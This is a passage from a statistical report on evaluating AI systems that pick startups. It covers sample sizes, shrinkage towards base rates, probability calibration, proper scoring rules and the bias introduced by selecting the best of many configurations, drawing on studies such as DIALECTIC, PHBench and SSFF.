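effective picks = picks ÷ (1 + (picks per year − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two picks from the same year. Suppose a system's precision averages 10% and varies between years with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, roughly in proportion to the variation on Product Hunt. Then ρ is 0.035² ÷ (0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.014.

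With 20 picks in each of three years, the 60 picks give about as much information as 48 independent ones. With 200 picks a year, the 600 picks give only about as much as 160 independent ones. Even with unlimited picks, the standard error would be about two percentage points, because the tester has seen only three markets. Adding years to the backtest can therefore reduce the error more than adding companies.

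Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which test questions come in groups and some groups are harder than others. Ordinary intervals were too narrow, even with a standard correction for groups. Only a model that gave each group its own success rate produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. A tester could fit the same kind of model with years as the groups, but with only two or three years, the result would depend heavily on the tester's assumption about how much years differ.

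DIALECTIC's sample comes entirely from 2021 watchlist entries, so even with many more companies it would provide little evidence of how the system performs in a different funding market.

Mixing investment years can also make a model look skilled when it isn't. The fund in Tang and Carson's study had written off none of its 73 investments from the latest two years but 30% of those between three and five years old. Across the full portfolio of 243, a model using only the year of investment could therefore rank the survivor above the write-off in 72% of pairs. To remove this effect, Tang and Carson tested DealsFlow only on investments at least three years old. Among those, ranking by year put 45% of pairs in the right order, which is no clear advantage over chance.

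### Pulling estimates towards the base rate

A precision of 8% from four successes may be the best single summary of the test, but it may not be the best forecast for the next 50 picks, because high figures from small samples are often partly luck. If a tester has reason to think that most such systems are only slightly better than the base rate, the tester should move the estimate some way towards the base rate, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

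A beta distribution makes the calculation simple. It can describe what the tester believed about the true precision before the test, and it has the same effect as adding some imaginary picks to the real ones:

adjusted precision = (successes + weight × base rate) ÷ (picks + weight)

The weight is the number of imaginary picks added to the real ones, with the imaginary picks assumed to succeed at the base rate. If 4 of 50 real picks succeeded, a weight of 50 and a base rate of 2% would add one success, making the adjusted precision (4 + 1) ÷ (50 + 50), or 5%. The 95% range runs from 1.7% to 10%.

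| Weight of the prior belief | Adjusted precision | Adjusted lift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| 10 picks | 7.0% | 3.5 |
| 50 picks | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| 200 picks | 3.2% | 1.6 |

The weight should depend on how much true precision varies between comparable systems. A weight of 50 amounts to assuming that true precision has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Investors' results offer a rough guide. Chen and colleagues put Y Combinator's lift at 1.7 and that of top-tier venture firms at 2.9, so a lift of 4 based on four successes deserves some scepticism. But few AI systems have been soundly tested, and nobody has good data on how much their precision varies.

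Bowyer and colleagues use a different prior, in which every precision from 0% to 100% is equally likely. That is reasonable for exam questions but odd for startups, because it pulls estimates towards 50%. With two successes in six picks, it would raise the investors' estimated precision from 33% to 37.5%, whereas a prior worth ten picks at the 25% base rate lowers it to 28%. Bowyer and colleagues note that more specific priors are controversial because the choice can be arbitrary. A tester can therefore report the raw counts and the results for several prior weights, so that readers can choose their own.

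Shrinkage affects small samples most, so it can change which of two systems ranks higher. Giving VCBench's 9% base rate the weight of only ten picks lowers DeepSeek-V3's precision to 47.9% and GPT-5's to 48.5%. GPT-5 moves ahead because it made more picks.

### How many picks are enough?

One way to calculate how many picks a backtest needs is to set a maximum width for the confidence interval for precision. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest a width of 10 percentage points or less for medical models. For a precision of 8%, that takes about 113 picks, or 2,260 companies if the system picks one in 20. But an interval from 3% to 13% is very wide when the base rate is 2%. Narrowing it to 6% to 10% would take about 700 picks from 14,000 companies.

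The other way is to choose a difference that the test should be able to detect. By convention, researchers use a 5% significance level, counting differences in either direction, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Suppose that the base rate is known to be 25%, as in DIALECTIC's data, and a system's true precision is 35%. The standard formula gives:

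picks = [1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65)]² ÷ (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 157

This formula uses a smooth approximation to the binomial distribution. In an exact calculation, 157 picks give about 77% power, and 80% power requires about 165 picks. Both numbers exceed DIALECTIC's entire test set of 130 companies, most of which a useful system would reject.

| True difference | Picks needed | Expected successes |
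|---|---|---|
| 8% against a known 2% | 98 | 8 |
| 35% against a known 25% | 157 (about 165 by exact calculation) | 55 to 58 |
| 5.6% against 3.2%, both estimated | about 1,150 in each group | 64 and 37 |

The top row comes from an exact calculation, because the approximation is poor when the expected counts are so small. A fourfold lift takes fewer than 100 picks to detect, but the original example had only 50. If the system's true precision is 8%, a repeat of that test would have a power of only 57%, which is its chance of distinguishing the system from random picking.

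The bottom row compares the success rates that Chen and colleagues report for top-tier venture firms and Y Combinator. This comparison takes far more picks because both rates are low, they differ by only 2.4 points, and the tester has to estimate both. A firm that made four investments a year, the average in the survey by Gompers and colleagues, would need almost 290 years to make 1,150 investments.

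## Converting scores into probabilities and checking calibration

A fund can weigh DIALECTIC's decision score against the price of a company's shares only after the score has been converted into a probability. The conversion requires past companies with known outcomes, and a few dozen successes provide little data for it.

### From a score to a probability

The most common method is logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling after the computer scientist John Platt. It assumes that each extra point of score multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so the logarithm of the odds follows a straight line:

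log odds = a + b × score

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds))

A computer finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed outcomes most likely. The value of *a* sets the overall level of the probabilities, and *b* sets how fast they rise with the score.

Suppose a tester fits the line to companies of which 25% succeeded, as in DIALECTIC's data, and gets a = −1.2 and b = 0.03. A 10-point increase in the score then multiplies the odds of success by about 1.35. The score here is the difference between the two sides' grades before the adjustment for caution, which would change only the value of a.

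| Score | Log odds | Probability at a 25% base rate | At 14% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −2.70 | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0 | −1.20 | 23% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 21 | −0.57 | 36% | 22% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 57% | 40% | 7.6% |

The last two columns correct for a different base rate. The tester adds the same amount to every company's log odds:

correction = ln(new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

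The correction for going from a 25% base rate to 2% is −2.79. This is the same odds conversion as for precision and depends on the same assumption about error rates. A score of 21 means a 36% chance of success in the filtered sample, about 22% if the base rate is the 14% estimated for the funds' whole watchlist, and 3.3% among the thousand startups.

Leaving out this correction can produce figures that are far too high. *SSFF* (Wang, Ihlamur and Alican, 2024) describes another system that uses language models to assess startups. GPT-4 sorted founders into five levels of experience, and 92% of those at the top level had succeeded, compared with 24% at the bottom. But half the founders in that sample were successes. At a base rate of 1.9%, the two figures become about 18% and 0.6%. One of SSFF's prompts gives the uncorrected percentages to the language model that makes the decision.

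A similar problem arises when developers give successes extra weight in training. Ihlamur and colleagues weighted each success about 126 times as heavily as each failure when they trained their logistic model on Product Hunt launches, which had the same effect as making the two equally common. The model's F0.5 was highest at a cutoff of 0.97. Corrected for the base rate, an output of 0.97 corresponds to about a 20% chance of success.

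Isotonic regression is more flexible than logistic scaling because it only requires that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose 40 companies are sorted by score into four groups of ten, which have 1, 3, 2 and 6 successes from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. The second group did better than the third, so the method merges them and gives both their combined success rate. The four groups get probabilities of 10%, 25%, 25% and 60%.

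### Why 32 successes allow only a simple conversion

DIALECTIC's validation set has 129 companies and about 32 successes. Isotonic regression would work on individual companies rather than groups of ten, so one company could form its own step. If the highest-scoring company succeeded, any later company with a score at least as high would get a probability of 100%. Even random scores would put a success at the top about a quarter of the time. They would also put about three failures below the lowest-scoring success on average, and any later company that scored as low as those failures would get 0%.

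Logistic scaling avoids such extremes because it estimates only two numbers, but even those are uncertain. If successes outrank failures in 70% of pairs, and 32 of 129 companies succeed, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for b that extends about 60% either side of its true value, or from 0.012 to 0.048 in the example. If the probability at a score of 0 stays at 23%, a company with a score of 50 could have anywhere from a 35% to a 77% chance of success.

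With 32 successes, a tester can therefore fit two numbers at most, and a careful tester would also move the slope, b, part of the way towards zero, just as shrinkage moves a precision towards the base rate. Bae and colleagues used the validation set to choose the system's settings, so a line fitted to that set would probably be too steep. DIALECTIC ranked companies in the test set no better than chance, so a line fitted to that set might be almost flat and give nearly every company the base rate as its probability.

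### Fitting and measuring on the same launches

Testing a conversion on the data used to fit it is an easy mistake to make with any dataset. Ihlamur and colleagues describe making it with PHBench, which has more successes. They fitted isotonic regression to the average score of several models on the 6,753 launches in the validation set, and tested it on the same launches. Precision among the top 100 was 13%, compared with 8% for the uncalibrated scores. They treat 8% as the unbiased figure. They note that they could have avoided the problem by fitting the conversion on the training set, which has 372 successes, and using different launches to fit the model and the conversion.

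Isotonic regression never puts a lower score above a higher one, but it can change precision by creating ties where lower-scored companies in the data succeeded more often than higher-scored ones. In the example with four groups, the top 20 companies by original score include 6 + 2 = 8 successes. After the merger, the second and third groups are tied. A list that fills its last ten places at random from those two groups includes 8.5 successes on average. The extra half a success comes from knowing the outcomes, so it would not carry over to new companies. Something like this probably happened around the hundredth place in PHBench's ranking, where the whole difference in precision amounts to five launches.

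### Averages, slopes and bins

A tester can start by comparing the average forecast with the base rate. Ihlamur and colleagues told three Gemini models the base rate, 0.78%, in the prompt and asked for a probability for each launch. The forecasts averaged 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.5% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Those averages correspond to about 88 and 34 successes among the 6,753 validation launches, of which 53 actually succeeded. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The models could have passed this check by repeating the number in the prompt for every launch. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that Google's training of the newer models may have overcorrected for overconfidence, but they did not test this.

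An average can also be right because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The calibration slope can reveal one common pattern of such errors. To estimate it, a tester fits the same line as in logistic scaling, but uses the log odds of the forecasts in place of the scores. If the forecasts are calibrated, the slope b is 1 and the level a is 0. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too far apart. For example, suppose the slope is 0.5 and companies forecast at 2% succeed 2% of the time. Those forecast at 8% then succeed only about 4% of the time, and those forecast at 0.5% succeed about 1% of the time.

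Slopes are hard to estimate even with a lot of data. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured them for 429,000 contracts on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, whose prices people often read as probabilities. In political markets, prices were persistently too close to 50%, which means a slope above 1. With cautious assumptions about the errors, roughly half of the variation in slopes between kinds of contract was noise. A tester who compares slopes between industries using a few dozen startup successes would learn very little.

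A reliability diagram shows calibration across the whole range of forecasts. The tester groups companies with similar forecasts into bins and plots each bin's success rate against its average forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points should lie close to the diagonal, though on average they will be farther from it when the bins contain fewer companies.

If a bin contains 50 companies, each with a forecast of 4%, two successes would match the forecast exactly. But even if the forecasts are calibrated, the number of successes will range from 0 to 5 about 99% of the time, which puts the bin's point on the diagram anywhere from 0% to 10%. If the companies' true chance of success were 8%, twice the forecast, the bin would still contain five or fewer successes 79% of the time.

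The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the forecast and the success rate, with each bin weighted by its number of companies. Random variation always adds to the ECE because gaps in both directions count as positive. In the bin of 50, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would show an average gap of 2.1 percentage points. When successes are rare, poor forecasts can also have a low ECE. If 2% of companies succeed, forecasting 0% for all of them gives an ECE of only two percentage points.

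### Scoring each forecast

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one figure. It is a proper score, which means that forecasters get their best expected result by stating the true probability. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is:

p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Accuracy, however, can be just as high when q differs from p. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of 60% and 100% for an event with a 60% chance. Both predict that the event will happen, so they have the same accuracy, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

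When successes are rare, a forecast can get a Brier score close to zero without any skill. If 1.9% of companies succeed, forecasting 1.9% for every company scores 0.019 × 0.981, or about 0.0186, and forecasting 0% for every company scores 0.0190. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a forecast that gives every question in a group the same base rate. This comparison shows whether a model's forecasts are better for having read the individual questions.

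Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows where it comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each bin and that bin's success rate, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the bins' success rates and the overall base rate, and is higher when the forecasts separate successes from failures. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the companies.

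The table applies this to the three sets of forecasts for the thousand startups from the beginning of the report. The first figure in each pair is the forecast for the 50 picks, and the second is for the other 950 companies.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 0.0117 | 0.0002 | 0.0196 | 0.0311 | 0.162 |
| 8% and 1.7% | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0196 | 0.0194 | 0.095 |
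| 2% for all | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |

The forecasts of 40% and 10% rank the companies well, but their Brier score is much worse than that of a constant forecast at the base rate. The forecasts of 8% and 1.7% are calibrated and have a lift of 4, yet their Brier score is only 1% better than the constant forecast's. About two-thirds of that gain would disappear if three of the 50 picks had succeeded instead of four, with the total still at 20 successes.

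The log score in the last column is another proper score. For each company, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. A company that succeeds scores 2.5 if its forecast probability of success was 8%, and 6.9 if it was 0.1%. The Brier score gives these two forecasts nearly the same penalty, because its penalty for a single company can never exceed 1.

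The log score is useful for rare successes, but one bad forecast can dominate it. If a company succeeds after a forecast of 0%, the penalty is infinite. Isotonic regression can produce forecasts of exactly 0%, so a tester who uses it has to set a minimum probability in advance.

### When ranking holds but calibration fails

A conversion can stop working when the base rate changes, even if the scores still rank cases just as well. For example, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, forecast whether the price in each of five Australian regions would rise above 600 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour within the next 24 hours. They mainly wanted to know whether a language model's reading of market notices would help, but the figures below come from their model without text. They developed it on data that included July 2022 to July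 2024 and tested the final version on August to October 2026.

| | Development period | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts followed by a spike | 14.0% | 1.56% |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Reliability | 0.0002 | 0.0019 |
| Resolution | 0.0151 | 0.0002 |
| Brier score | 0.104 | 0.017 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast at the observed rate | 0.121 | 0.015 |

The ranking held up in the final test, but the average forecast was 2.6 times the observed rate. The model did worse than the constant forecast, which it had previously beaten, even though its Brier score (lower is better) fell to a sixth of its earlier value. The calibration error far outweighed the gain from ranking. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat harsh, because nobody could have known the observed rate in advance.

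The test also included only five spikes, on three days, whereas an early projection that counted spikes slightly differently had suggested 20 to 34. Of the test's 30,720 forecasts, 480 were followed by a spike, but those 480 all refer to the same five spikes. Even the finding that the ranking held up therefore rests on very few events.

The same could happen to a fund after a funding boom. A conversion fitted to the Product Hunt launches of 2020 would have forecast far too many successes for those of 2022. A downturn also leaves fewer successes, which makes the error harder to notice and correct. Anyone planning a new test can prepare by calculating how many successes to expect at the lowest base rate of recent years. PHBench's test set of 13,468 launches has 103 successes, but at the 2022 rate it would have had about 67.

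### How many successes a calibration check needs

Most of the guidance on sample size comes from medicine, where researchers check whether a model's predicted risks hold for new patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 events, meaning patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar suggestion from the statistician Ewout Steyerberg of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more than 250 of each.

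Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the patients. They took a model that predicts whether people in hospital with covid-19 will get worse, assumed its predictions were perfectly calibrated, and simulated many samples of 100 patients, with about 43 events in each. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0% to 30% between samples, so a single sample could easily have made a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated.

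| Events in the sample | Typical spread of the estimated risk between samples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 408 | 5 to 15 points |

Riley and colleagues chose 408 events because that number gives a 95% interval for the calibration slope that is 0.3 wide, for example from 0.85 to 1.15. They needed only 182 events to check the average forecast with the precision they wanted.

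Startups probably need more successes than this for a slope check, because investment scores separate companies less well. When most forecasts are close together, the data contain little information about the slope. Applying the same method to a calibrated system that ranks 70% of pairs correctly, and assuming that its log odds follow a bell curve among both successes and failures, gives these numbers:

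| Base rate | Companies needed | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 2,000 | about 500 |
| 2% | about 16,000 | about 330 |

DIALECTIC's test set has about 33 successes, which is enough to check the average forecast to within about a third. An evaluator could therefore detect a system that forecast twice as many successes as occurred, but 33 is far too few for a useful calibration slope or reliability diagram. PHBench's 103 test successes only just meet the minimum in the medical rules.

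### How well calibrated are language models?

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of miscalibration on startups. They gave GPT-4o a short description and the founders' backgrounds for 50 startups, 10 of which had succeeded. The model picked all 10 successes, but its precision was only 21.3%, barely above the 20% base rate. Those figures imply that it picked 47 of the 50 startups.

The best version of SSFF did somewhat better. Of the 33 startups it picked, 9 succeeded, a precision of 27%. But it still recommended two-thirds of the companies when only a fifth had succeeded. A shorter account of the same project, *Startup Success Forecasting Framework (SSFF)*, also reports that language models systematically over-predict success, on different data with a 10% success rate. Wang and colleagues think the models give too much weight to founders' claims, though their test did not isolate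 that cause.

The models in this test gave yes-or-no recommendations, so converting those into probabilities could not have helped much. All 47 picks would have received the same probability, about 21%, and the other three a probability near zero, so the conversion would not have distinguished between the 47.

GPT-4o does not always over-predict success. On VCBench, it picked only about 450 of the 9,000 founders, or 5%, although 9% were successes. The prompt and the information supplied seem to strongly affect how often it predicts success, so a tester cannot measure a model's over-prediction in one system and apply the same correction in another.

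Researchers have much more data on general forecasting questions. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, three-quarters of them in sport. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all had an ECE between 4.1 and 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the prices on the prediction market that supplied the questions. These three models were better calibrated than the market, but they had seen its prices before making their forecasts. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a gap too small to show that the model was better overall.

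*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) found worse calibration for Claude Sonnet 4 than Yang and colleagues did. The model was overconfident, with an ECE of 10.4 points on 1,614 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket. The gap could be due to the different questions, or to Yang and colleagues supplying news and market prices and running the model in its reasoning mode.

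An ECE of four points would be poor for startups, because at a base rate of 2%, forecasting 0% for every company gives an ECE of two points. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but *CHAIN* (2026) describes calibration as "a critical bottleneck for reliability" in language models' forecasts. *CHAIN* also argues that conversions applied after forecasting do not address the source of the bias, such as giving background information as much influence as direct causes. Its method, which separates the two before forecasting, improved calibration and accuracy on eight benchmarks.

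Conversions work well when the new questions resemble the old ones. Dai and colleagues fitted logistic scaling and isotonic regression to 1,917 earlier questions from the same two sites. On the later questions, logistic scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 10.4 points to 3.4, and isotonic regression cut it to 3.8. Both methods improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and left the ranking almost unchanged.

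The human crowd's average forecast had an ECE of 5.5 points, larger than that of the converted forecasts, but a far better Brier score of 0.061. The crowd was much better at telling which events would happen, which the ECE does not measure.

The same conversions failed when Dai and colleagues applied them, without refitting, to 3,208 questions from a different site, Kalshi. For another model, Qwen3-32B, logistic scaling raised the ECE from 9.7 points to 14.8, and isotonic regression raised it to 14.1. A fund that borrows a conversion fitted to another fund's watchlist could likewise end up with worse probabilities than it started with. The researchers' own method, which uses a small language model that reads the question as well as the original forecast, lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE to 5.9 points. But they trained the small model on thousands of questions with known outcomes, far more than any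 fund has for its own startups.

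## Allowing for the number of systems and settings tried

The confidence intervals and calibration checks so far apply to a system that its developers chose before seeing its results. Developers often try many prompts, models and settings on the same companies and keep the combination that does best. Part of that best result is luck, so it usually overstates how well the system will do on new companies.

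### The best of 20 useless systems

Suppose 20 systems have no skill. Each picks 20 companies at random from a population in which 10% succeed, so each finds two successes on average. The chance that a particular system finds five or more is 4.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.0432)^20 ≈ 59%

A developer who reported only the best system would therefore report a precision of at least 25% and a lift of at least 2.5 more than half the time. *BRIDGE* (2026) explains that the highest of many noisy scores is too high on average, even though the score of a single model fixed in advance is right on average.

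The problem is worse when successes are rare, because luck then produces larger differences relative to the base rate. The table shows the average result for the best of 20 systems with no predictive skill, each making 20 picks.

| Base rate | Successes for the best system | Its precision | Its apparent lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.1 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 9% | 4.6 |

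In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that this bias is largest when samples are small, outcomes are noisy and the candidates are almost equally good. Startup backtests often meet all three conditions.

The example assumes that the 20 systems choose independently, but real configurations of one system tend to pick similar companies. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect of this kind of similarity in their own program, which tries dozens of statistical models on a dataset and keeps the best. Choosing the best model on the test data inflated its measured accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of what a formula based on each model's separate error predicts. The models were all tested on the same cases, so an easy set raised every score without favoring any model.

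*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) found similar overlap in a language model's search for trading strategies, where about a hundred strategies were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. If the 20 startup systems were equivalent to seven independent ones, the chance that the best found five or more successes would be 27%, still six times the chance for a single system.

### PHBench's winner on the private test set

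Ihlamur and colleagues ran 144 experiments with four kinds of statistical model and combinations of them, and compared the results on a validation set with 53 successes. Their final model averages the outputs of three earlier ones. They then scored it on the private test set, which has 103 successes.

| | Validation set | Test set | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model: average precision | 0.126 | 0.037 | 71% |
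| Final model: F0.5 | 0.284 | 0.097 | 66% |
| Logistic regression: average precision | 0.044 | 0.024 | 45% |
| Logistic regression: F0.5 | 0.127 | 0.045 | 65% |

Ihlamur and colleagues attribute the fall in the final model's average precision to choosing among 144 configurations. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the simple logistic regression also did much worse on the test set. Selection may have inflated the logistic regression's validation results too, since its F0.5 equals the best among 20 logistic regressions. But the validation launches may also have been easier to rank. If this difference in difficulty alone explained the 45% fall for logistic regression and affected both models equally, the final model's average precision would have dropped to about 0.069. Its further drop to 0.037 would then come from selection and other ways the developers fitted the model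 to the validation set, such as the isotonic conversion.

The team also tried fewer than 144 different things. At least 14 experiments have zeros on every measure, which suggests that the runs failed, and nine others share the same average precision and discrimination.

The final model still beat logistic regression on the test set, both in the paired comparison of average precision described earlier and in F0.5, where it scored 0.056 higher (interval 0.006 to 0.122). A search can therefore find a better model even when that model's score during the search is much too high.

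Even the test result may be slightly too high, because the team scored several versions on the test set. An earlier leading model had a slightly higher F0.5 than the final model on the validation set (0.289) but scored only 0.050 on the test set, about half the final model's score. Ihlamur and colleagues state that they decided before any test to average three models, and that averaging five or eight gave similar results. Their rule was to pick the models with the highest validation F0.5, but the third model ranked seventh in their log, so there was some room for choice. Because they tested so few versions, though, the inflation should be much smaller than on the validation set.

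### Tuning DIALECTIC on 129 companies

Bae and colleagues tried different numbers of rewriting rounds and surviving arguments on their 129 validation companies. They kept the combination with the highest AUC-PR, which was two rounds and four arguments per side.

With only about 32 successes, the winner could easily have come first by luck. The best of ten independent random rankings would have an average precision of roughly 0.34, well above the chance level of about 0.28. The best of ten versions of DIALECTIC would gain less from luck, because their arguments all draw on similar facts.

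On the 130 test companies, AUC-PR was lower than on the validation set and no better than chance. Bae and colleagues had split the companies at random and given both sets the same share of successes, so differences in market or base rate cannot explain the drop. The likely causes are tuning and sampling luck, and they acknowledge that performance is sensitive to both the settings and the sample. The test figure is the better guide to how the system would perform on new companies, provided that nobody adjusted the system after seeing that figure.

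Two rounds may not be the best setting. A tester could draw many bootstrap samples from the 129 companies and count how often two rounds and four arguments still rank first. If that combination ranked first only a third of the time, a fund would have little reason to prefer it to a one-round version that takes less compute.

Choosing the cutoff can cause the same problem. Bae and colleagues plot precision and recall on the test set for every possible value of τ, the adjustment for caution. A fund that chose the most attractive point on that curve would be tuning on the test companies, and should expect lower precision from its next picks.

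### Mixing development cases with fresh ones

Qu developed the system for judging business ideas on 198 companies and tested it on 198 others, with 48 successes in each set. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Cases | Successes / picks | Precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 35 / 48 | 73% | 0.7292 |
| Fresh | 27 / 51 | 53% | 0.5357 |
| Both together | 62 / 99 | 63% | 0.6301 |

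The combined figure uses twice as many companies, which makes it look more reliable, but Qu had used half of them to choose the system's threshold. When converted to the full cohort's success rate as before, the fresh results give a precision of about 25%, compared with 33% for the combined results.

Some of the gap between the two sets may be luck. If the system's true precision were the same in both, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. In a later cohort, 1,027 completed cases gave an F0.5 of 0.651 (interval 0.598 to 0.707) after weighting, which supports a higher estimate. But those cases were not a random part of the planned sample, because Qu had put off the rest to save money.

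Overfitting is clearer in more flexible versions of the system. A search over 30 adjustable numbers reached an F0.5 of 0.75 to 0.77 on the cases used to fit them but only 0.53 to 0.58 on cases left out of the fitting. Qu also tried 46 extensions, such as new checks and prompts. The best scored 0.662, against 0.630 for the existing system, a gain too small to be convincing when it is the best of 46 attempts.

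### Choices that leave no trace

PHBench's log lets readers see how large the search was. Many other choices never appear in a paper, and each can change the result.

| Choice | Example in a startup backtest |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether missing data counts as an argument against a company |
| Model | Which model, version and temperature to report |
| Threshold | How far the arguments for must outscore those against |
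| Success definition | A Series A or a Series B, within 12 months or 18 |
| Cutoff date | The day a fund lists the company or the day of its first funding announcement |
| Exclusions | Whether to drop companies with missing records or middling outcomes |

Five prompts, three models, four thresholds, three definitions of success, two cutoff dates and three exclusion rules already make 1,080 possible backtests. Each option may be reasonable. For example, Bae and colleagues used the announcement date because funds probably decide closer to that date than to the day they first list a company.

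In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether an irrelevant number sways language models' estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing among them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that well-meaning researchers face the same risk, because they must choose some settings and may not know about the defaults that determine others.

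Few researchers in the neighbouring field of AI trading report how many systems and settings they tried. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, used language models to check 75 papers with trading tests. Of these, 39 did not discuss the issue. Another 23 gave a number of trials, but 13 of those counted only repeat runs of one configuration. Only 17 papers (23%) disclosed the size of their search or adjusted for it.

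### Locked test sets and outside scoring

The simplest remedy is a locked test set. Developers make every choice using data on other companies, then run the finished system once on the test companies. Qu has kept 1,199 cases untouched for this purpose.

A locked set can reveal when a strategy chosen from many trials performs worse on new data. In the trading study *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026), a language model's best strategy among 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the period used for the search, but only 0.18 in the later, held-out period. Holding all the shares gave 1.15 and 0.60 in the same periods.

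A locked set does not protect against leaked outcomes. Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns, and its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second. The other drawback for startups is that the few successes must be split between tuning and testing. Locking away half of DIALECTIC's companies left only about 33 successes for the final test and about 32 for all the tuning.

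PHBench's maintainers keep the test outcomes private and score the forecasts that researchers send in, which makes it harder to tune a system on those outcomes. But if someone submits 20 versions and reports the best, it can still score well by chance, as in the example of the 20 useless systems. Limiting submissions helps, as does a leaderboard that reveals only improvements, in rounded steps, as Gençay describes. The maintainers can still see the outcomes, so avoiding this tuning in their own entries depends on their discipline.

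### Using every success

Nested cross-validation avoids permanently setting aside a large part of the data. The tester divides the companies into, say, five parts, chooses the best settings using four of them, and tests that choice on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing once. DIALECTIC's test would then include all 65 successes instead of about 33. The extra rounds need not take much more computation, because each configuration needs to score each company only once.

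Different rounds may choose different settings, so the result describes the procedure for choosing a system, not the system a fund will use, as *BRIDGE* notes. The method also fails if the developers improved their prompts after seeing results for all the companies, because none of the data is then new.

A permutation test checks whether luck alone could explain the best result of a search. The tester saves every configuration's scores, shuffles the outcomes among the companies, and records the best result any configuration gets with the shuffled outcomes. Repeating this thousands of times shows how good the best result would be if no configuration had any skill. If only 2% of the shuffles produce a best result as good as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling only among companies from the same year prevents a system from getting credit for favouring boom years.

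This test automatically allows for configurations that make similar picks. However, it requires the scores of every configuration, including abandoned ones, and the tester must repeat any step that used the outcomes, such as fitting a conversion. The test can provide evidence that some skill exists, but it does not estimate the winner's precision. Finance has a related test, White's Reality Check, which *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes as a bootstrap over all the strategies examined.

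Some finance researchers use a shortcut to calculate a minimum score from the number of strategies tried and how widely their results vary. Gençay shows that adding mediocre near-copies of strategies can lower this minimum, because they reduce the variation faster than they raise the count. Copies can't lower the minimum in a permutation test, because adding strategies to a group never lowers its best score.

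### Registering the analysis in advance

Researchers can also publish a dated plan before they run the test. For a startup backtest, the plan would fix all six choices in the table, with the exact model version and the full text of the prompts. Vaccaro also proposes that researchers disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. Without that disclosure, a developer could try many combinations, register only the best one and present the rerun as a fresh test.

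Registration is weaker for a backtest than for a new experiment, because the companies, their outcomes and the model already exist. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this with 20 models on two tasks where they knew there was no real effect. Configurations that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other.

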